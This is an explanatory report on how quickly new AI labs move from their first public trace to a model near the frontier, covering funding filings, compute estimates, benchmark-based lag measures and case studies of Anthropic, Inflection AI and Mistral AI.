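# How long new AI labs take from first public signal to first competitive model

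## How a new AI lab gets to its first model, and what outsiders can see

The frontier is the capability of the best publicly released AI model at a given date, and a frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose models close to it. These models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from summarising text to writing computer code. Since 2021, dozens of new companies have set out to reach the frontier, and a few have come close. A company's lead time is the number of months between the first public trace of it and its first model near the frontier. People who rely on public sources can have at most that much notice, and most will have less.

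Regulators, security agencies and the specialists who test models for dangerous abilities can prepare for a new developer only if they know one is coming. Caputo (2025) argued that for several years regulators were in a fairly good position to know, because training ever larger models takes scarce chips and energy, and they could track which companies were acquiring both. They could also estimate roughly how capable the next model would be from "scaling laws", the regular relation between a model's performance and the resources used to build it. This approach helps most with companies that are already being watched. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns against rules that apply only to developers above a certain size, because small developers can build very influential models, and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example.

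Governments have also underestimated how fast AI rivals were catching up. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had closed in faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. This is only indirect evidence about young companies, because Axios was describing whole countries. Still, the agencies misjudged the pace despite having much better sources than the public.

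### From founding to release

A lab starts with a few people who know how to train large models, and such people are scarce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of experts who could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication in the hundreds to thousands, while CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* estimates that about 519,000 people worked in AI development in the United States in March 2026. An observer could in principle list the smaller group and track their job changes. Departures are often the earliest trace of a new lab and can come before the company has a name. But they are weak evidence, because people leave for many reasons and a departure shows intent only if somebody says what the leavers plan to do.

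The founders then register a company. Many countries keep public company registers, so outsiders may see the entry early, but it often holds little more than a name, an address and a date.

The first outside money can leave a better record, at least in the United States. A company that sells shares privately under an exemption called Regulation D must send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The deadline runs from the date the first investor is irrevocably committed by contract, according to the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024). The form lists every director and executive officer and the amounts sought and raised, and anyone can read it on EDGAR, the SEC's online filing system. A post on Proformative (2013) cautioned founders who still had day jobs about these disclosures. A company needs an EDGAR account before it can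 file, and its business address becomes public once the SEC grants the account, according to the SEC's *What is Form D?*

Some companies file late or not at all. *Three Firms That Engaged in General Solicitation Settle with SEC*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the SEC has historically not made the deadline an enforcement priority and that a company that misses it keeps its exemption. The National Law Review described cases in which nearly $300 million of share offerings went unreported until the SEC intervened. The fines totaled $430,000.

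Press reports may appear before the paperwork, since investors and founders talk while a deal is still open. A leak about early talks shows intent, but funding shows scale only if the amount is large enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

A lab with a rich parent company can skip all of this. DeepSeek, for example, has the backing of the investment firm High-Flyer. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) remark in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese companies from outside the AI industry quite often build good models from scratch. Their example is Meituan, a delivery and reviews company, which developed a model with 560 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). An outsider who watched only new companies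 and funding rounds would have had no reason to look at Meituan.

Most of the money goes on computing. Labs train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, or on similar specialised chips. They wire large numbers of these chips together into a cluster to work on one job. Outsiders can find chips and the buildings that hold them more easily than they can connect them with a particular lab. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews what Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found using permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres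 above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that social media posts and news reports can also reveal construction.

Finding the owner does not help much when the lab rents its computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese lab, did all its research and development on rented cloud computing, and that its rival Z.ai relied mainly on outside providers. In such cases, the public learns of the rental contract only if one side announces it or a reporter hears of it. Once public, a large chip or cloud deal is among the clearest signs of scale, and the deal usually has to come before the main training run.

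Before the final training run, a lab tries out ideas on small models, generates artificial training data and trains models that it will never release. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over slightly later periods. A lab can therefore spend heavily for a long time with nothing to show the public. The total research computing budgets of MiniMax ($141 million) and Z.ai ($216 million) became public only because both companies listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish accounts.

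Research papers are one of the few traces of this stage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests systematically collecting and analysing published AI research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with open scientific literature as part of its checks on nuclear programmes. A paper can show what a team can do, where it is heading, and sometimes how many chips it used. The proposal is aimed at groups that do not hide, and a lab that publishes nothing leaves no such trace.

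The main run is called pretraining. The lab feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and the model gradually picks up general patterns from them. Bengio and colleagues give the duration as weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

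Denain and Wu assume that Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and reaches 15 to 35% of that speed in pretraining. At 25%, 10,000 of these chips running for 90 days perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. At their assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, the run costs between $32 million and $65 million. If the run took up the same share of the research computing budget as at the three companies above, the whole budget would be between $140 million and $675 million. So a new company with $30 million probably can't yet train a model near the frontier this way, while one with $600 million may well be able to.

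This example cluster is also about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. Even when a data centre is visible, satellite images show little about which tenant is training what.

Post-training follows pretraining and refines the raw model for particular uses. The lab trains the model further on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Post-training takes less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour, so adverts for people to write or grade answers can be a late clue. The stages often overlap, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

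The last step is release. Some labs offer the model only through an app or a paid connection to their own servers. Others release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can download and run it. Either way, outsiders can now test the model. If nobody had noticed the lab before the release, its lead time is zero.

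### What job postings reveal

Labs have to recruit, and most do some of it in public. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and read them for signs of strategy (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, 2026).

They found that OpenAI had 15 openings for work on a consumer device, which the descriptions suggested was portable and battery-powered, with a camera and its own AI chip. Another 21, about 3% of its listed roles, were for designing its own AI chips. Anthropic had none of those, but it was hiring engineers to oversee data centres that outside firms design and build, and three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts. xAI advertised 27 roles for people who produce or label training data, work that other labs mostly outsource or keep less visible. Over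 the past year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, while research made up only 12% and 7%, respectively.

Denain and Hutcheson are cautious about inferring team size or number of hires from counts of job postings. Twenty openings might belong to a large, growing team or to one that does not exist yet, and one advert might produce ten hires or none. They found postings most informative about new projects, since it is hard to tell whether a role on an existing product means anything new.

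A more basic problem with using this method to spot new labs is that it requires knowing whose hiring pages to read, as Denain and Hutcheson did. A founding team that recruits former colleagues privately doesn't need a hiring page, and a lab operating in secret won't publish one. Searching all job adverts instead would take a lot of sifting, since CSET counted 331,445 postings for AI development jobs in the United States in 2025, or about 900 a day. Existing archives also concentrate on well-known companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of postings for two firms, Anthropic and OpenAI.

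Job postings are more useful when outsiders already know a lab exists and want to learn about its resources. Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise in June 2026 with six Chinese companies. They found that Moonshot was hiring staff to procure cloud computing and data centres, MiniMax was hiring staff to help build its own data centres, and DeepSeek was advertising a data-centre role in Inner Mongolia. An outsider could reasonably conclude that these companies were expanding, but not that any of them had enough computing to train a model near the frontier, because the adverts didn't include how much they had. Epoch AI's newsletter edition of the study adds that a company with no postings in an area may still plan to enter it, possibly with existing staff.

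A new lab's hiring page is mostly supporting evidence. It can establish intent if the company states in its job adverts that it trains its own large models, but the page often appears after the founders have raised their first money.

### Which date counts

A lab can leave so many kinds of public trace that it has half a dozen plausible starting dates. Lead times are comparable only if the choice of starting date follows the same rules for every lab.

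A trace counts from the day the public could read it, even if the event it describes happened earlier. The two dates can be years apart, and Epoch AI's database of AI companies has a separate field for each. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from OpenAI. The company's 2022 revenue became public in August 2023, and the figure of 50 million weekly ChatGPT users in March 2023 came from a paper published in September 2025. If a founder recalls a private conversation in a later interview, the count does not start from the date of that conversation. A Form D counts from the day it appears on EDGAR, even though the investor signed earlier.

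The trace must also point to a particular group. A rumour that some senior researchers are planning a company does not qualify, nor does an order for 10,000 chips from an unnamed buyer.

Finally, an informed reader must have been able to understand the trace at the time, without knowing how the lab would turn out. This is the hardest condition to apply honestly. Anyone who works backwards from a famous lab will find a register entry or a cryptic post that looks meaningful, but many companies that never trained a model left similar traces. Ready-made lists have the same bias. For their database, You and colleagues had no formal inclusion criteria and prioritized companies with models near the frontier or with large commercial weight, so a lab tends to enter the database after it has succeeded.

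The first signal is the earliest trace that meets all of these conditions and shows that the group meant to build large AI models. The scale signal is the first public evidence that it had the money or computing power for a model near the frontier. You et al. sort funding rounds into early discussions, late discussions and closed rounds. A report of early talks can be a first signal, but the scale signal requires committed money, because talks can fail. One announcement can be both signals, for instance when a company first becomes known by announcing a very large round.

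An invented lab, Osier, shows how much depends on the choice.

| Date | Event | What the public could read that day | Months to competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January, year 1 | Three researchers agree to found a lab | Nothing | 21.4 |
| 2 February | They register Osier Holdings | A name and an address | 20.6 |
| 1 March | One of them posts that she has left her job | A departure, with no reason given | 19.6 |
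| 20 April | A newspaper reports that the three are seeking money to train general-purpose models | Who they are and what they intend: **first signal** | 18.0 |
| 26 May | Osier files a Form D for $30 million | Officers and amount | 16.8 |
| 15 November | Osier announces a $600 million round that closed on 20 October | Enough money for a large model: **scale signal** | 11.2 |
| 10 March, year 2 | Osier releases a small model, well behind the best | The first model | 7.3 |
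| 20 October, year 2 | Osier releases a model near the frontier | The first competitive model | 0 |

Osier's founders would probably say that it took them more than 21 months. Someone following the news had at most 18 months' notice, and for the first seven months there was no public evidence that Osier could afford its plans. Counting from the scale signal, it took 11 months, about half the founders' figure. Both signals are worth recording, because a watcher with limited time may reasonably ignore a group that has a plan and $30 million.

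Chance affects which public signal comes first, and so changes the measured lead time. If the post of 1 March had mentioned a plan to train large models with two named colleagues, the lead time would have been 19.6 months. If the newspaper had missed the story, the next candidate would have been the Form D, though it is debatable whether three well-known names and a sum of money make the lab's purpose clear enough. If a parent company had funded the lab, there might have been no funding report or filing. The first public signal could then have been the small model of March in year 2, which would cut the lead time to 7.3 months.

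The end point needs as careful a definition as the start, because the lead time depends on how close to the frontier a model must be to count as a lab's arrival. Osier's lead time from the first signal was 18 months, but it would have been 10.6 months if its small model had counted.

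## When a first model counts as near the frontier

The end of a lead time is harder to date than the start, because it depends on a judgement about quality, and a lab's first model is often too weak to count. The Chinese company Baichuan released its first model in June 2023, and it scores about 86 on Epoch AI's capability scale, compared with 126 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. When Epoch AI compared American and Chinese progress, it left out the first model in each country's series, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier.

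Labs also choose which benchmark results to publish, so they can report only the few on which their model does best. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions or tasks, so it becomes less useful as models improve. Epoch AI puts the useful life of a benchmark at one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum. A fair test therefore needs a common scale and a cut-off that rises with the frontier.

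### Putting different tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt at such a scale. It combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model, and two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

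Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 should score 12% on it, and one with a capability of 150 should score 88%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope, the model with a capability of 150 should score 27%. So if a new lab's model scores 27% on the harder benchmark, its capability is also about 150, even if it has no score on the easier one.

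Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks let them place the benchmarks on a common scale.

Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

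Every score has a margin of error. Epoch AI estimates it by randomly resampling the benchmark results many times, allowing repeats, and refitting the whole index each time. This gives a range of scores for each model. In its May 2026 data, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (confidence interval 155.4 to 165.8) and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 (153.1 to 164.1). GPT-5.5 was probably more capable, but the two intervals overlap heavily.

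A model's overall score also doesn't show what it is good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top overall score, 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but Astra was three points behind Fable on software engineering. Even a top score on the index doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for employees.

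### Turning a score into months

The lag of a model is the time between its release and the earlier date on which some other model first reached the same score:

lag = D − T(S)

D is the release date, S is the score, and T(S) is the first date on which any model scored S or higher. The lag is zero if no earlier model had scored that high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the same formula with a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counts only proprietary models when finding T(S).

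Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. The model scores 127.7 in an Epoch AI data set that runs to December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the first model to reach that level, on 13 May 2024, so the lag is 71 days, or 2.3 months. Raschka (2026) also found a 71-day lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using another Artificial Analysis index. The agreement between two different scales is reassuring, though they won't always agree.

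A model's lag behind the frontier has to be measured on the day of its release, because it grows afterwards. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind.

A quicker method is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's rate of improvement, but the two methods can give quite different answers. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models (whose weights are not public) by an average of 8 points since January. It had earlier found that the frontier had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Dividing 8 by 15 gives 0.53 years, or 6.4 months, but Epoch AI reported an average lag of only four months for the same period.

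Most of the difference comes from near-ties. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the random redraws. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months, which leaves only 0.4 months to explain. The division assumes that the frontier climbs steadily, but it jumps with each major release. The slope is also uncertain. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 13 to 18 points a year, so 8 points could represent anything from 5.3 to 7.4 months.

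The choice of slope matters even more over longer periods. Before April 2024 the frontier rose by only about 8 points a year, and applying that slope to a model from 2026 would roughly double its estimated lag.

Published estimates of how far whole groups of models lag differ for similar reasons. Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison treated scores as equal if they were statistically indistinguishable, while its comparison of American and Chinese models allowed a difference of one point. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses a version of the index built for cybersecurity.

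| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, ECI (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Open-weight behind closed, ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 with a strict match |
| Chinese behind American, ECI (Epoch AI) | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Best open-weight model at release, Artificial Analysis (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
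| Best Chinese and best American open-weight models at release, Artificial Analysis (Raschka) | November and December 2026 | 64 and 175 days |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity ECI (Barry) | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The Chinese and open-weight figures overlap heavily, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### Public and private benchmarks

All these lags depend on which benchmarks are used. In 2026 researchers compared open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are mostly kept from developers. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, they measured how long it took an open-weight model to cross it after the first closed model had. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

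The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests, or fail to remove all test questions from their training data. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the ECI and says its four-month figure may be too low. But the figure from private tests may be too high. To protect their questions, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Some private tests have also partly leaked, in ways that probably helped the closed models.

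A new lab's own announcement usually relies on public benchmarks, and the lab chooses both the tests and the settings. If its figures suggest a lag of five months, private tests might put the model eight or nine months behind. Such figures are a reason for outsiders to test the model, but they can't establish that it is near the frontier. They are better evidence that a model is not near the frontier, because a lab that looks a year behind on results it chose is very unlikely to be closer. This reasoning is less certain for new labs that keep their weights closed, because the comparison did not separate new developers from old ones.

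The ECI reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the developer. These results may take weeks or months to arrive, but the end date is still the model's release date, because that is when its capability became available.

### The six-month test

By default, a lab's first competitive model is its first released general-purpose model with a lag of six months or less on the ECI. The score and the date of the earlier match must come from the same version of the index, and near-ties do not count as matches. Epoch AI's allowance for near-ties makes sense for averages, but here it would favour new labs that outsiders have barely tested. A model with few results has a wide margin of error, so its gap to the leader is less likely to be statistically significant.

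The six-month cutoff is a convention, but it seems reasonable. Under a strict match, the best open-weight models were about six months behind the frontier in early 2026, and the flagship releases in Raschka's comparison were mostly two to six months behind at launch. A lab that keeps up with the best open-weight developers will therefore usually pass. Amazon's Ergo model, which was 175 days behind on the Artificial Analysis index, would have passed by about a week.

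At the current pace, an alternative cut-off of three months allows a gap of less than 4 points, which is often smaller than the margin of error on a single score. A cut-off of twelve months allows 15 points, three quarters of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The exact cut-off hardly matters if a lab's lead time is similar under all three, but a single figure would mislead if the lead time changes by a year.

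Six months of progress at the frontier was about 4 points of capability before April 2024 and has been about 7.5 since. A recent model can therefore be further behind the leader in capability and still meet the six-month cutoff.

### Ranking developers instead

A simpler rule would count a lab as near the frontier once it is among the top five developers. This rule avoids any conversion into months and would suit an agency that can watch only five companies. However, the fifth-ranked developer can be much closer to the frontier at some times than at others.

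When Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023, it ranked third among developers whose released models have a score in Epoch AI's data to December 2025. It ranked that high because there were few competitors, even though it was 16 months behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had reached a higher score in March 2022. By the end of 2025 there were many more competitors, and the fifth, sixth and seventh developers (Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek) were within 0.6 points of one another. Alibaba's score had a confidence interval 13 points wide, so the order of the three was close to arbitrary.

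A lab's rank also depends on whether the ranking counts developers or models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed five models with scores between 166 and 169 in October 2026, all from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A sixth-placed model from a fourth company would fail a top-five test that counts models but pass one that counts developers. Rank is still worth recording next to the lag as a sign of how much attention a lab would have attracted.

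### Models from 2022 and 2023

Early models have few benchmark results, and many of those come from the developers. The standard ECI leaves out models from before 2023 and any model with fewer than four benchmarks. Epoch AI relaxed these rules for its study of how fast the frontier advances, and some of the error margins became very wide. GPT-3.5's margin runs from 104 to 122, which is more than two years of progress at the pace of those years.

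Newer indexes don't solve this problem. yaroslavvb warns that the Artificial Analysis index relies on today's hard benchmarks, on which models from 2023 score too low to be ranked reliably. One small model from early 2024 ranked above stronger rivals and had to be removed by hand. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that measuring all past models with one set of benchmarks is a mistake.

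For these years it is safer to work out the lag at both ends of the confidence interval. Llama 2 70B scores between 96 and 117. At the top of that range it was 16 months behind, and at the bottom nearly 18, so it fails the test either way. A model released at the same time with an interval from 106 to 125 could have been 16 months behind, level with GPT-3.5, and failed, or four months behind, level with GPT-4, and passed. The next step would be to compare it with those two models on benchmarks on which all three had been tested at the time, under similar conditions. If that doesn't settle it, the verdict is "unclear", and the lead time becomes a range that ends with the lab's first model to pass clearly.

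In this period, the lag can also make a model look further behind than it was, because the frontier barely moved after GPT-4. The best Chinese model of May 2024 had taken 14 months to match GPT-4, but it was less than 2 points behind the best model available at the time. The record should include both the lag and the gap in points when they differ this much.

### How a verdict can flip

More recent models can be just as hard to classify. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score may change even if nobody has tested it again. Lee reported 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1; in Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter, the scores were 169 and 166.

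Alibaba, an established Chinese technology company, released Qwen3-235B on 29 April 2025. Two versions of Epoch AI's data lead to opposite verdicts on it:

| | Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch AI, data to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Qwen3-235B | 135.5 | 139.3 |
| First model to reach that score | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | o1, 17 December 2024 |
| Lag by dates | 7.5 months: fails | 4.4 months: passes |
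| Points behind OpenAI's o3, then 13 days old | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Lag at 15 points a year | 6.9 months: fails | 5.9 months: passes |

o1-mini's score barely changed between the two versions, staying at about 136.5, while Qwen3's rose by almost 4 points and passed it. Qwen3's score may have risen because there were more test results, or because Epoch AI had stopped scoring each setting of a model separately. In the later data, no model scored above o1-mini until o1 came out three months after it, so a tiny change in score around 136.5 moves the lag from 7.5 months to 4.4, with no possible value in between.

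The later data are inconclusive. Qwen3's confidence interval in those data runs from 133.6 to 141.5, and o1-mini's score falls well inside it. Alibaba was among the top five developers on the day of release, but only in fifth place and a hundredth of a point ahead of DeepSeek. Qwen3 is best treated as a borderline pass on the later scores, with the earlier failure noted beside it.

How much a wrong verdict changes a lab's lead time depends on how soon the lab releases a better model. Alibaba's next version of Qwen3 came out on 25 July 2025 and passed easily, with a lag of 3.3 months. If Alibaba had been a new lab with no earlier candidate, the disputed verdict would have changed its lead time by 2.9 months. For a lab that releases one large model a year, the same small shift in a score could add a year to the lead time.

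## American and European labs founded from 2021 to 2023

Anthropic, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, xAI and Reka AI all started between 2021 and 2023 and released large general-purpose models of their own. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI passed the six-month test between 13 and 26 months after their first signals, though the evidence for Mistral comes from a single model. Inflection and Reka may have passed too, but the evidence is limited, and neither later released a model that clearly passed.

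Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release on 14 March 2023, while the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

Because of this long lead, the six-month test sets the same deadline for every later model that scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, GPT-3.5 (March 2022) scores 118.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8, and no model released in the year between them scores in that range. The test therefore matches any later model in the range to GPT-4's release date, 14 March 2023. Such a model passes if it came out by mid-September 2023 and fails if it came out after that, whether it was half a point behind GPT-4 or seven.

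### Anthropic

The first public sign of Anthropic came on 29 December 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research and a future Anthropic founder, was leaving. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, probably with more research and less product development. Amodei had told OpenAI's staff earlier that month, but the count starts with the public announcement.

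OpenAI's announcement narrowly qualifies as a first signal, though this is debatable. OpenAI mentioned no company and no plan to train large models, and one reader asked in an online discussion what the new project was. But OpenAI credited Amodei with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and quoted him on the shared goal of safe artificial general intelligence, so an informed reader could reasonably have expected him to go on building large models. On a stricter reading, the first signal came on 28 May 2021, when Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems".

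The funding round was also the scale signal. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, about a sixtieth of what 10,000 H800 chips can do in 90 days. Chips cost more per operation in 2021, but $124 million would still have paid for many runs of that size. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported a few days later that around 12 other OpenAI research alumni had joined, so the company also had people who knew how to use the money. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, partly to build large-scale infrastructure for experiments.

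Anthropic published research on a large model about 15 months before it released one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021) described experiments with a 52-billion-parameter model, a little under a third the size of GPT-3. That model doesn't count as Anthropic's first because the public could not use it, but it showed that the company could train large models. Anthropic trained the first Claude in 2022, held it back for some months, and released it on 14 March 2023.

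GPT-4 came out on the same day as the first Claude. Claude's lag is zero if it was better than GPT-3.5, because no earlier model had matched it, and a year otherwise.

Epoch AI has no score for the first Claude or for Claude 1.3, the April 2023 update. It gives Claude Instant, a smaller and cheaper version, a score of 121.5, about three points above GPT-3.5. Other results from 2023 also put Claude above GPT-3.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Anthropic reported 77% for Claude 1.3, while OpenAI reported 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4. The two companies prompted their models differently, so the real gap between Claude and GPT-3.5 may be smaller than seven points. Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, provides more independent evidence. In May 2023 Claude ranked second there, behind GPT-4 and ahead of GPT-3.5.

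Claude therefore counts as competitive, with a lead time of 26.4 months from OpenAI's announcement or 21.5 months from the funding round. If Claude 1.3 was the first competitive version, both lead times are about a month longer.

Anthropic was not yet level with OpenAI, however. Claude 2, released on 11 July 2023, scores 119.2, which is 6.6 points below GPT-4 and only half a point above GPT-3.5. It came out 3.9 months after GPT-4, but at the frontier's pace in those years, 6.6 points is more than nine months of progress. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Instant outscores the larger Claude 2, whose confidence interval runs from 106 to 125.5. The first Anthropic model to lead the index was Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024, 38 months after OpenAI's announcement.

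### Inflection AI

The first public signal from Inflection came on 8 March 2022, when its founders announced the company. They were Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. They wanted people to be able to talk to computers in ordinary language, which in 2022 strongly suggested large language models.

The scale signal came about two months later, in mid-May 2022, when reporters found an SEC filing in which Inflection disclosed $225 million in funding. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that spring, took an estimated 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, about an eighth as many as the 90-day run on 10,000 H800 chips. Inflection could afford to train a similar model.

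The company opened its chatbot, Pi, to the public on 2 May 2023 and introduced the model behind it, Inflection-1, on 22 June. Like the first Claude, Inflection-1 has no ECI score, so the verdict depends on how it compared with GPT-3.5. When xAI announced its own first model that November, it published a comparison that included both:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Inflection-1 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
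| MMLU (exam questions) | 70% | 73% | 73% | 86% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57% | 63% | 63% | 92% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 48% | 35% | 63% | 67% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24% | 16% | 24% | 43% |

Inflection-1 beat GPT-3.5 on two tests and lost on the other two, by a wide margin in programming. If it was slightly better overall, it passed with a lag of 3.3 months, but if it was slightly worse, its lag was more than 15 months. The verdict is therefore "unclear". Even a pass would not mean much, because Inflection-1 was far behind GPT-4 on all four tests.

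Inflection's next model, Inflection-2, was much better but does not count as competitive. The company announced it on 22 November 2023, after training it on 5,000 H100 chips with about 10^25 operations. Inflection reported an MMLU score of about 80% and ranked the model behind only GPT-4, which was by then more than eight months old. Inflection-2 was not yet available in Pi, so its lag at release was even longer.

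Inflection-2.5 followed on 7 March 2024. Inflection said it reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. It came nearly 12 months after GPT-4, although frontier models had improved so little in that time that the gap in capability may have been small. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff.

Inflection's lead time is therefore 15.5 months if Inflection-1 counts as competitive. If it doesn't, the company never released a competitive model, despite having two years and well over $1 billion in funding.

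### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta, registered Mistral AI in France on 28 April 2023. The first public signal came on 13 June, when the company announced a seed round of €105 million (about $113 million) to build large models that could compete with OpenAI's. Counting from the registration instead would add only 1.5 months to Mistral's time to a competitive model.

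Mistral's seed round fell just short of a scale signal, though it was very large for a company a few weeks old. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the 90-day run on 10,000 H800 chips. A lab that makes such a run typically needs a research computing budget of at least $140 million. Mistral raised a further €385 million in December 2023, which was clearly enough.

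The company released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023, 3.5 months after the seed round. It is small enough to run on modest hardware and scores about 111, well below GPT-3.5. Its lag was more than 18 months. Mixtral 8x7B, released that December, scores about the same as GPT-3.5 and also does not qualify as competitive.

Mistral Large, released on 26 February 2024, scores 120.9 in Epoch AI's June 2026 data. That is almost exactly level with Anthropic's best model at the time and well ahead of every other developer's except OpenAI's, so Mistral ranks third among developers with scored models. Google's Gemini Ultra has no score but was probably better, which would make Mistral fourth, still comfortably within the top five.

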